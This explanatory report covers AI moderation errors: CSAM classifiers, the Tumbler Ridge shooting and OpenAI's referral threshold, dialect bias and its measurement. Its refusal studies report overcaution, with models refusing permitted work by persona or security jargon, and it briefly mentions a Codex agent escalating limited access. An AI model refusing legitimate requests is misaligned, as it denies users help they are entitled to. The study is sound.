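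### Why hash matching and classifiers make different mistakes

A hash is a short code computed from a file. With the simplest kind, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or resizes a picture.

Hash matching can recognise only images already on the company's list of known abuse material. It can flag an innocent picture if someone added that picture to the list by mistake, or if its perceptual hash is very close to that of an abuse image. A mistaken entry affects everyone who uploads that picture. A correct match can also point to an innocent person, such as a moderator testing a filter or someone whose account a criminal has hijacked.

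A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse. This is the only way to find new material automatically, including pictures of a child who is being abused now. But the classifier can mistake a bath-time photograph, a medical picture or a picture of a young-looking adult for abuse, and no person has already reviewed the image to catch the mistake.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier of this kind, free to approved organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives early results. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

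Neither figure is exactly an error rate, because some of the other 28% at fal may have been abuse images that were already known, and invideo AI may have found rule-breaking that it didn't consider worth a ban. If Anthropic's classifier were as accurate as OpenAI's was at fal, and nobody checked its flags, at most about 565 of Anthropic's 2,018 reports would have been mistaken. But Anthropic uses a different classifier and may well remove many errors before reporting.

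The new classifier seems to be a large improvement on OpenAI's old one. In OpenAI's test on uploaded images, it flagged an estimated 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 300. The number of innocent images flagged would fall from 700 to 220.

Text raises a different problem, because the account holder may not have written it. In the forum post *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, jungwuk blamed a ban on a chat-moderation bot whose instructions told it to delete sexual content involving children. In a later post, jungwuk instead blamed a translation tool on a Minecraft server, saying it had passed a stranger's message through the account. OpenAI rejected the appeal. The change makes jungwuk's story hard to rely on, and jungwuk doesn't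 mention any report to the police. But both explanations are technically possible, and a report in such a case would name the account holder.

OpenAI is adding a warning for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT, explaining the consequences and directing them to help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours, and may close the account or report the user to the authorities after repeated violations. The warning might lead a person troubled by their own urges to seek help. An innocent user would find it harder to contest the warning, because the conversation that could show the mistake would no longer be in their account.

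### The father whom Google reported

The best-known mistaken report, which Kashmir Hill described in the *New York Times* in August 2022, predates ChatGPT. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the photographs to his Google account, and two days later Google disabled the account.

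Google's classifier flagged the photographs and a person at Google reviewed them, but the reviewer apparently didn't know that a doctor had wanted them. Google reported Mark to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't tell Mark, who had lost his email address and Google phone number. Google still refused to restore the account after Mark told it what the police had found. Hill also found a father in Texas whom Google had reported in much the same way and the police had cleared.

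The REPORT Act of 2024 added child sex trafficking and the enticement of children to the offences that companies must report. It also requires companies to keep what they reported for a year instead of 90 days, which gives the police more time and may preserve evidence that clears someone.

Parents can now also send such a picture to a chatbot and ask whether the swelling looks infected. A classifier could repeat Google's mistake, but the parent's question would appear next to the photograph. A reviewer who read it would have the explanation that Google's reviewer seems to have lacked.

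### How many reports turn out not to be criminal

European police forces have published rough figures on what happens to reports from NCMEC. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of them in 2024 and found that 99,375, or 48%, were not relevant under German criminal law.

Some of the 99,375 reports concern material that is lawful in Germany but that an American company must report, and others contain too little information to establish a crime, so not all of them were classifier mistakes. Irish figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022, separate these cases better. Of 4,192 reports, the police confirmed 852 (20%) as child sexual abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The rest fell between these two categories.

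Most of these reports came from social networks and messaging services, so they are weak evidence of how accurate AI companies' reports are. But they show that a report can pass through a company and NCMEC and still concern someone who committed no crime. Police also need staff to sort the reports. At ten minutes each, sorting the 99,375 German reports would have taken about 16,600 hours, which officers could have spent helping children in danger.

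### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the suspect in a Canadian shooting had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might carry out real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it.

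OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that a reviewer had considered both a ban and a referral to the police, but that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The company also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause them and their families. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI first contacted them about her after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

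Survivors and victims' families give a different account in their lawsuits. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven families sued in April and 30 new complaints followed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the RCMP, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about the department's head "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part.

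The plaintiffs make the central allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. The Journal's report supports them only in part, since it confirms that some employees wanted to call the police but doesn't say why the leaders refused. A court may be able to settle this by ordering OpenAI to produce its internal messages.

The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed until the police had published her name. Banning a suspected attacker without telling anyone is an odd compromise. The company judges her dangerous enough to lose the service, but it leaves her free to act and makes it harder for itself to notice if she becomes more dangerous.

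A referral might not have prevented the attack either. The Journal reports that local police had already visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They might have added OpenAI's report to her file and done nothing more. But an officer who knew about those guns would probably have taken the conversations more seriously than OpenAI could, because the company knew only what she had typed. This is a good argument for referring borderline cases, at least where the police are likely to know something about the person.

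### What changed after the attack

O'Leary promised Canada's ministers that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds of its violence-detection software, and direct distressed users to local helplines. She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals "several months ago", before the shooting, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

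In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

On 21 September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company had declined to give the provincial government the shooter's conversations. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the suit depends on a duty to warn the police that no court has yet applied to an AI company. If the province wins, companies will have a strong financial reason to report more people.

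British Columbia's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that governments should require companies to report violent threats instead of letting them regulate themselves. A legal duty would stop companies from keeping quiet to protect their reputations. But if the law punished companies only for failing to report threats, as the rules on child abuse material largely do, they would probably report almost anything that sounded violent.

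### How much OpenAI's criteria leave to judgement

In its April 2026 post, OpenAI says its criteria for notifying the police are flexible because a user may pose an "imminent and credible risk" without discussing the target, means or timing of an attack.

It is reasonable to consider reporting a user who names no victim, weapon or day, since someone planning to shoot his colleagues has no need to tell a chatbot the date. But such a user can look much like a novelist or an angry man who will calm down by morning. Without those details, a reviewer has to rely on less definite signs, such as how often the user returns to the subject or whether he seems to be rehearsing.

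OpenAI doesn't define "imminent" or say how probable an attack must be. It says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account, which suggests that it has come to interpret the word quite loosely, since the attack came eight months after the ban. The company may have seen signs of a more immediate danger in June 2025, or hindsight may have influenced its view. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the conversations.

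The criteria also cover only harm to other people. When the user is the one at risk, OpenAI says it directs them to crisis services and, in the most serious cases, to emergency help. It may also tell a teenager's parents if they have linked their account to the teenager's. Many people threaten both themselves and others in the same conversation, and the reviewer then has to decide which danger matters more.

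### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a little more than two a day. In the first half of the year, it had sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reports more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, or how many of the referrals were false alarms. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it hasn't promised to include these numbers.

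OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over a two-month period to talk through killing his son, who is eight, and attacking the police. Rijo, citing a report that relied on the BBC, writes that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his detention in June, so the referral probably isn't one of the 200.

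His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because "Then I kill him while he sleeps" could be a plan or the user's turn in a story that the chatbot had started. The police should get both sides of the conversation.

If the farmer meant what he wrote, OpenAI's referral may have saved a child's life. If he didn't, he lost nearly two months of freedom and is still barred from seeing his son over something he never intended to do. An arrest doesn't show whether he meant it, so a company shouldn't count arrests as proof that its referrals were right.

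### Whether companies should report more people

The case for reporting more people is that a massacre can't be undone, while most people can recover from an unnecessary police visit. Chatbots may also make some attacks more likely. Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning, though one cautioned that attackers' motives are usually complex and that individual cases don't prove the technology caused the violence.

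One argument against lowering the bar for reporting users is that attackers are rare, so most people who trigger a flag are innocent. A lower bar would mainly add people who look less dangerous than those the company already reports. Some of them are in crisis. A new mother might tell a chatbot that she keeps picturing herself dropping her baby down the stairs. Such unwanted thoughts are common after childbirth and don't usually mean that the child is in danger, but a police visit could terrify her and make her afraid to tell a doctor. If the person is psychotic or suicidal, a visit can end in violence, especially if the police expect a killer.

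Fear of being reported could also silence dangerous people. A man who thinks about shooting his colleagues may stop mentioning it to ChatGPT, which then couldn't discourage him or suggest that he get help, and OpenAI would lose its chance to notice him.

Whether a company should report more users depends on how many attacks the extra reports prevent and how much they harm innocent people. In an invented example, a company that reports 200 people a quarter lowers its threshold and reports 2,000. Of the additional 1,800, two would have attacked someone, and the police stop one of them. The other 1,798 never intended any harm. If most of them only have a short conversation with police at their door, many people would accept that to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. If one in 200 spends 54 days in jail, as the Brazilian farmer did, nine innocent people lose nearly two months each. If the additional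 reports include no real attackers, they cause this harm without preventing any attacks.

Whether OpenAI should report more users to the police depends on how many of the extra reports would be right and what the police would do with them. OpenAI doesn't publish information on either. Until it does, the evidence supports a modestly lower threshold for reporting than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, when several employees had read the conversations and wanted to call the police. The evidence doesn't support reporting everyone a classifier flags for violence.

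Companies can also respond without contacting the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes several measures that OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also give less practical detail to users whose recent conversations show warning signs. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for violating its rules on violence.

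A mistake with any of these measures usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, though a violent parent could be more dangerous to a teenager than an officer would be. None of them will stop an adult who has a gun and has made up his mind. They are better suited to the much larger group of users whose conversations are worrying but give no sign of a plan.

When a company calls the police, it can reduce the harm of a mistake by telling them how sure it is, what innocent explanations it considered and whether the user seems to be ill. A dispatcher could then send a mental-health team where one is available. The company should also ask what the police found and reconsider the ban if they clear the user. Google refused to reconsider Mark's ban after the police cleared him.

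## Testing whether some users are wrongly flagged more often

A provider can have a low average false-positive rate even if most of the people it wrongly flags belong to one small group. Suppose a service has 1 million innocent users, of whom 50,000 write in a particular dialect. In a year, its classifier wrongly flags 2% of the dialect's speakers and 0.1% of everyone else. The average is about 0.2%, but the dialect's speakers, who are 5% of these users, make up just over half of the people wrongly flagged.

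The provider won't notice that it wrongly flags some groups of users more often unless it measures each group separately. Researchers have done this for many moderation systems, but not for decisions to close people's accounts.

### How the mistakes become unequal

Classifiers learn from examples that people label, and those people can misread speech that differs from their own. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) looked at ratings of posts in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate these posts as offensive. The annotators' race made no difference, so hiring people of several races may not solve the problem.

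Scarce training data can cause mistakes too. If a classifier learns from plenty of harmless English text but mostly harmful Thai text, it may treat Thai script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose training data includes examples designed to break this link between script and label.

A moderation model can also treat a word as a sign of harm because abusive people often use it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) note in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that Google's Perspective tool gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a test of four older models on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. The models correctly classified only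 about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it.

Some signals, such as VPN use, don't depend on what a user writes. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October used VPNs, but many people use them for privacy or because their government censors the internet. VPN use is therefore weak evidence of misuse.

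In *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*, asd_qi, a developer on Google's forum, blamed a ban on a proxy that kept changing their connection's apparent location. A proxy like this could plausibly lead to a ban, but it probably didn't here, because the developer later mentioned removing OpenClaw, the third-party program involved in other bans, and Google's staff replied that they were automatically reversing bans linked to such tools.

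### The 2019 studies of African American English

Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that widely used collections of labelled tweets associated features of African American English with toxicity. According to Sabadin and colleagues, models trained on these collections labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if the researchers told them its likely dialect, which is good evidence that some of the bias came from the annotators.

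Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They ran these classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who wrote mostly in African American English and 14.5 million by people who wrote mostly in Standard American English. A statistical model had estimated each person's dialect by linking words to the ethnic make-up of American neighbourhoods.

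One classifier labelled 17.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in Standard American English. Another labelled 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. The gap was smaller for harassment, at 3.2% and 2.3%. Only one classifier's "racism" category had a significantly higher rate for Standard American English, and it contained almost no tweets from either group.

These figures measure how often tweets were flagged, rather than how often they were wrongly flagged, because the researchers did not know which tweets were actually abusive. Part of the gap could therefore reflect what people wrote. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing tweets containing the same word, and the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. They also expected white users to write more racist abuse than Black users, which makes the higher hate-speech figures for African American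 English hard to explain without bias.

### Current filters, dialects and languages

Many newer moderation systems are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models and two simpler systems in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply condemning an insult, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds safety-detection software. The table shows some results for the two larger guard models.

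| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 63.5% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both models wrongly flag harmless sentences at fairly similar rates across languages. These rates are high because the researchers chose difficult sentences and because the models normally judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The rates at which the models miss hate speech vary much more. Both miss more of it in Hindi than in any other language tested, yet someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that they treat Hindi speakers best.

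Other work also suggests that speakers of less common languages suffer more from safeguards missing harmful requests than from false flags. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, while still answering harmless ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of a set of harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The clearer disadvantage for the African languages was more frequent irrelevant or incoherent answers.

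Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models, Qwen and Gemma, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man, while others phrased the instruction in African American English or Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Qwen never refused. Gemma sometimes failed to complete the sentence but didn't openly refuse. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, this happened 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the prompt was in African American English and 95 times when it was in Standard English with no biography.

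Only the instruction was in dialect, and the researchers had written it themselves, so this doesn't show that dialect no longer matters much. Many of the 630 failures may also have had causes other than suspicion. Replies such as a request for the full prompt counted as refusals, and the longer introduction may have confused Gemma. The result is decent evidence that a stated identity can change how a model responds, but weak evidence about how models respond to people who speak the dialect every day.

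There is a similar gap for people who learned English later in life. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users whose biographies said they had poor English, little education or a home outside the United States. Because the questions were in ordinary test English, the study doesn't show how a filter handles the mistakes of a real learner, who might write "how to kill the process of my neighbour computer" when trying to help his neighbour.

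### Refusals that depend on who the user claims to be

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, each after a short introduction from an invented user. The model refused conservative political requests from 44% of conservative users and 76% of liberal ones, and liberal requests from 68% of conservatives and 40% of liberals. It also refused requests for forbidden information more often when the user was female, young or Asian American. Refusal rates also varied with the user's favourite American football team, and were consistently high for fans of the Los Angeles Chargers.

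These percentages exaggerate how often ordinary users would notice a difference, because the researchers kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, five for each identity. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of forbidden information differed significantly. Some of the differences between ethnic groups may come from the wording of a few introductions. The political results are more reliable because they did not vary in this way.

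Newer models still do this, but not all in the same direction. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put political survey questions to several models. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 25.5% of the time for conservative users, 16.2% for liberal users and 11.9% for neutral users. It also refused white users more often than users of any other racial group. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of questions overall, and no user characteristic changed its rate by five percentage points or more.

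In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), some models never refused when given a Black persona, while others refused 40% of the time. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B refused to complete a survey about abortion for 61.2% of personas without a high-school education, compared with 4.2% of those with some college. None of the other models refused for any persona. But the model was answering the survey as a woman with that background, not responding to one, so this is only indirect evidence about real users.

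Callihoo and Singh (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, added a statement of sexual identity to 50 real questions about mental health. They found no substantial effect on how complete the answers were, but the answers to LGBTQIA+ users contained more unsupported assumptions. A provider can't tell from any of these studies which groups its own model disadvantages, so it has to test that model, and again after each update.

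### Subjects that sound like misuse

A user can be wrongly flagged more often because of the subject she writes about, whatever her identity or dialect. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over 5 million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The services flagged too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and too many replies that opposed hate speech. In one test of 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong.

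OpenAI's service did better overall, but it wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless texts in one collection and 41.1% in another, so a low error rate on one kind of text does not reliably predict the rate on another. Results also depend on which company's system is used. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that they rated identical content very differently, especially for some of the 125 groups mentioned.

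The reason for a flag can also depend on the group the text is about. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, found that moderation services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. A mistaken self-harm flag might produce a helpline number, while a mistaken violence flag might send the conversation to the staff who decide whether to call the police.

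Even recent systems still misclassify reclaimed slurs. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found high false-positive rates for them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The systems generally agreed least with the community labels on a slur reclaimed by Black people.

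Chance and Chang also tried telling ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. The instruction reduced false positives, but partly by making the model more lenient towards everyone, so the people a slur insults would lose some protection from hateful uses of it.

Filters have caused similar problems for fiction. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT wrote 3,309 plot summaries for 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial share of the summaries, and it flagged some genres more than others. A crime novelist's draft can probably trigger such a filter too.

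The evidence on sexual health is thinner. Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots might censor information about abortion and contraception. That worry is harmful in itself if it stops them from asking, but it doesn't show that anyone flagged them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72% of survey questions about abortion. But answering those questions meant giving a political opinion, and a model that declines to do so may still explain how a contraceptive works.

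Security jargon has a clearer effect. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims of permission, the models refused 13.7% of those same requests.

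A provider has some reason to distrust such claims, since an attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team". But at worst the provider should ignore a claim that anyone can make, rather than treat an honest student as more suspicious for making it.

### Two users' accounts of bans

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, tanwe describes losing a ChatGPT account while recruiting security specialists. Tanwe attributes the deactivation to candidates' CVs pasted into ChatGPT for sorting, which mentioned "penetration testing" and "exploit development" because the candidates had done this work for clients. OpenAI rejected an appeal with what looked like a standard message. A support employee then moved the case to a private ticket, and the post doesn't include the outcome.

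OpenAI has not confirmed that the CVs caused the ban, and tanwe may have left something out. But if the CVs did cause it, any recruiter in the field runs the same risk every working day, even if they never ask for help with an attack.

The other account comes from jungwuk, whose ban and conflicting explanations appear in the section on police reports. According to the first explanation, the ban resulted from a moderation bot's instructions, which listed "Sexual content involving children or teenagers" as content to delete. The ban email mentioned an earlier warning, which jungwuk claims never arrived.

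The explanation later changed, so this isn't a proven case of a misread moderation prompt. The mistake is still worth testing for, because a prompt that forbids something often contains the same words as one that asks for it, and the people who write moderation prompts are trying to keep abuse off their own services. A provider can't exempt all such prompts, because an abuser could disguise a request as a moderation rule. But it can check whether the rest of the conversation shows a bot deleting messages or a user trying to obtain them.

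### From unequal flags to unequal bans

The studies above count flags and refusals, not bans. A careful reviewer might dismiss the extra flags, and then the affected group would suffer more interruptions but not lose more accounts. If the reviewer misreads the group's dialect in the same way the classifier does, all of the inequality would remain.

Banning users after a set number of flags can turn a gap in false flags between groups into a larger gap in wrongful bans. Suppose innocent users in one group get an average of 0.5 false flags a year, those in another get 1, and the provider bans anyone who gets three in a year. If the flags occur independently, the provider will ban about 1.4% of innocent users in the first group each year and 8% in the second, which is more than five times the rate of wrongful bans for twice the rate of false flags.

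Published figures don't show whether some users are wrongly flagged more often. Anthropic's single total of 11.4 million bans doesn't show whether Arabic speakers or people in Nigeria lose accounts more often than others. Even a breakdown by language would not be enough without an estimate of how many bans in each language were mistaken.

### How to run the test

The simplest test uses pairs of innocent messages that differ only in wording. In the invented case of the heart tablets, one version might be "My father took his heart tablets twice. Could that kill him?" The other might be "My father has taken two times his heart tablets. He can die from it?" If the classifier flags the second version more often across thousands of such pairs, the wording is the likely cause.

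People who speak the dialect or language should write the test messages, or at least check them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a set of message pairs that crowdworkers made by rewriting real African American English tweets in Standard American English. Real tweets are more natural than invented ones, but people write differently to a chatbot than to their followers.

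To test whether a classifier wrongly flags some subjects more often, a provider needs messages that differ in topic but are all harmless in purpose. It could compare CVs from security specialists with CVs from accountants, or moderation rules about child abuse with moderation rules about spam. Someone who doesn't know the classifier's decision should confirm that each message is harmless. The labels in existing benchmarks aren't always reliable. HaloGuard's developers found one that labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful.

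The provider then compares the groups' false-positive rates. To tell two rates apart, it needs roughly this many messages per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| One group's rate | Other group's rate | Messages needed per group |
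|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | About 1.6 million |

At 0.1% and 0.2%, the 47,000 messages would produce only about 70 false flags, so a smaller test could easily miss the difference. The formula assumes separate messages for each group. With matched pairs, the provider often needs fewer messages, because it only has to look at pairs in which the classifier flagged one version and not the other. But if the provider created 23,500 messages by varying 50 sentences, the messages would not be independent, and the test would seem far more precise than it is.

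When a provider compares many groups, one will always have the highest measured error rate, even if the true rates are all the same. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with an identical true error rate of 10%. With 100 messages per language, the highest and lowest measured rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points. They recommend randomly reshuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. A provider should worry only if the observed gap is clearly larger.

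Matched messages show whether a classifier treats the same request differently, but the provider needs its own traffic to measure how often this affects real users. Because nearly all of that traffic is innocent, reviewers can check only the flagged messages and divide each group's mistaken flags by its total messages. The provider should repeat the calculation for accounts, counting the innocent users it banned. The sample-size formula also applies to accounts, so telling a wrongful-ban rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 innocent accounts per group.

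Providers know the language of a conversation and usually the country, but seldom a user's race or first language. They could ask volunteers for this information, or estimate dialect from the text, as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) did with a model trained on 60 million tweets. These estimates are often wrong about individuals and could be misused, so the provider should calculate group totals from them and then delete them, without storing them in any user's account.

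### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

A provider that finds a difference between groups has to decide what equal treatment means. It could aim for equal false-positive rates, so that innocent users in every group are equally likely to be flagged, or for equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. It generally can't achieve both when the groups have different rates of misuse.

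Suppose two groups have 100,000 users each, and the classifier flags 90% of misusers and 1% of innocent users in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misusers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Misusers flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Innocent users flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

Innocent people in both groups run the same 1% risk, but a flag is about six times as likely to be right in group A. Rearranging the formula for precision shows why:

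false-positive rate = detection rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If two groups have the same detection rate and precision but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. To raise precision in group B to 48% while still catching 90 misusers, the provider would have to cut false flags there from 999 to 99. Innocent people in group A would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

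The provider could equalise both measures by catching only 90 of the 1,000 misusers in group A, which would reduce precision there to 8%. But this would be unfair to the victims of the other 910. Only a classifier that never flagged an innocent user could be equally precise in both groups without catching a smaller share of misusers in one of them.

When comparing wrongful bans between groups, the false-positive rate per account is a better measure of fairness than precision, because it is the risk that an innocent customer faces. Precision still matters for deciding whether a flag justifies a ban.

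Good review makes the conflict much smaller. If reviewers confirmed every real misuser in the example and dismissed 99% of the mistaken flags, about ten innocent users in each group would remain flagged. Precision would be 99% in group A and 90% in group B, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 39.

A higher base rate of misuse in group A can statistically justify more suspicion of everyone in the group, and a provider may reasonably use it to decide which flags to review first. But the provider usually learns the base rate from its own reviewers. If they mistake a dialect for abuse, its speakers will appear to misuse the service more often, and that false figure will seem to justify flagging them more. Before relying on a difference in base rates, the provider should have people who know the dialect recheck a sample of the confirmed cases.

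## Making room for security, biology and AI safety research

A classifier can flag a researcher because her request is identical to an attacker's. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may ask a chatbot for a way past a login page in the same words as a thief who has no permission.

The rule they both agreed to depends on that missing fact. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. This includes work that also has legitimate uses, if someone does it with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission they have. A reviewer can sometimes infer intent from a whole conversation but usually can't check who owns a device or what a client agreed to.

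Biologists have the same problem when they ask how a mutation helps a virus infect human cells, because the answer could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The problem is worse for AI safety researchers, who have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works, so a careful experiment can look exactly like attempted misuse.

### The researcher who took apart a television

In April 2026, a security firm used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to take over a Samsung television. The firm gave Codex limited access through the television's browser, and Codex used that access to gain full control (Phan, 2026, *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV*). OpenAI was a partner in the project.

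Six months later, OpenAI banned a security researcher known on X as log4j, who had also used its services to study a Samsung television. Log4j had bought a 2025 model and was reverse engineering it, taking apart its code to work out how it functioned. Borja (2026), in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, reports log4j's claim that the television collected sound and screenshots to target advertising, and could even use a connected soundbar as a microphone. Millions of people might want to know about this if log4j is right.

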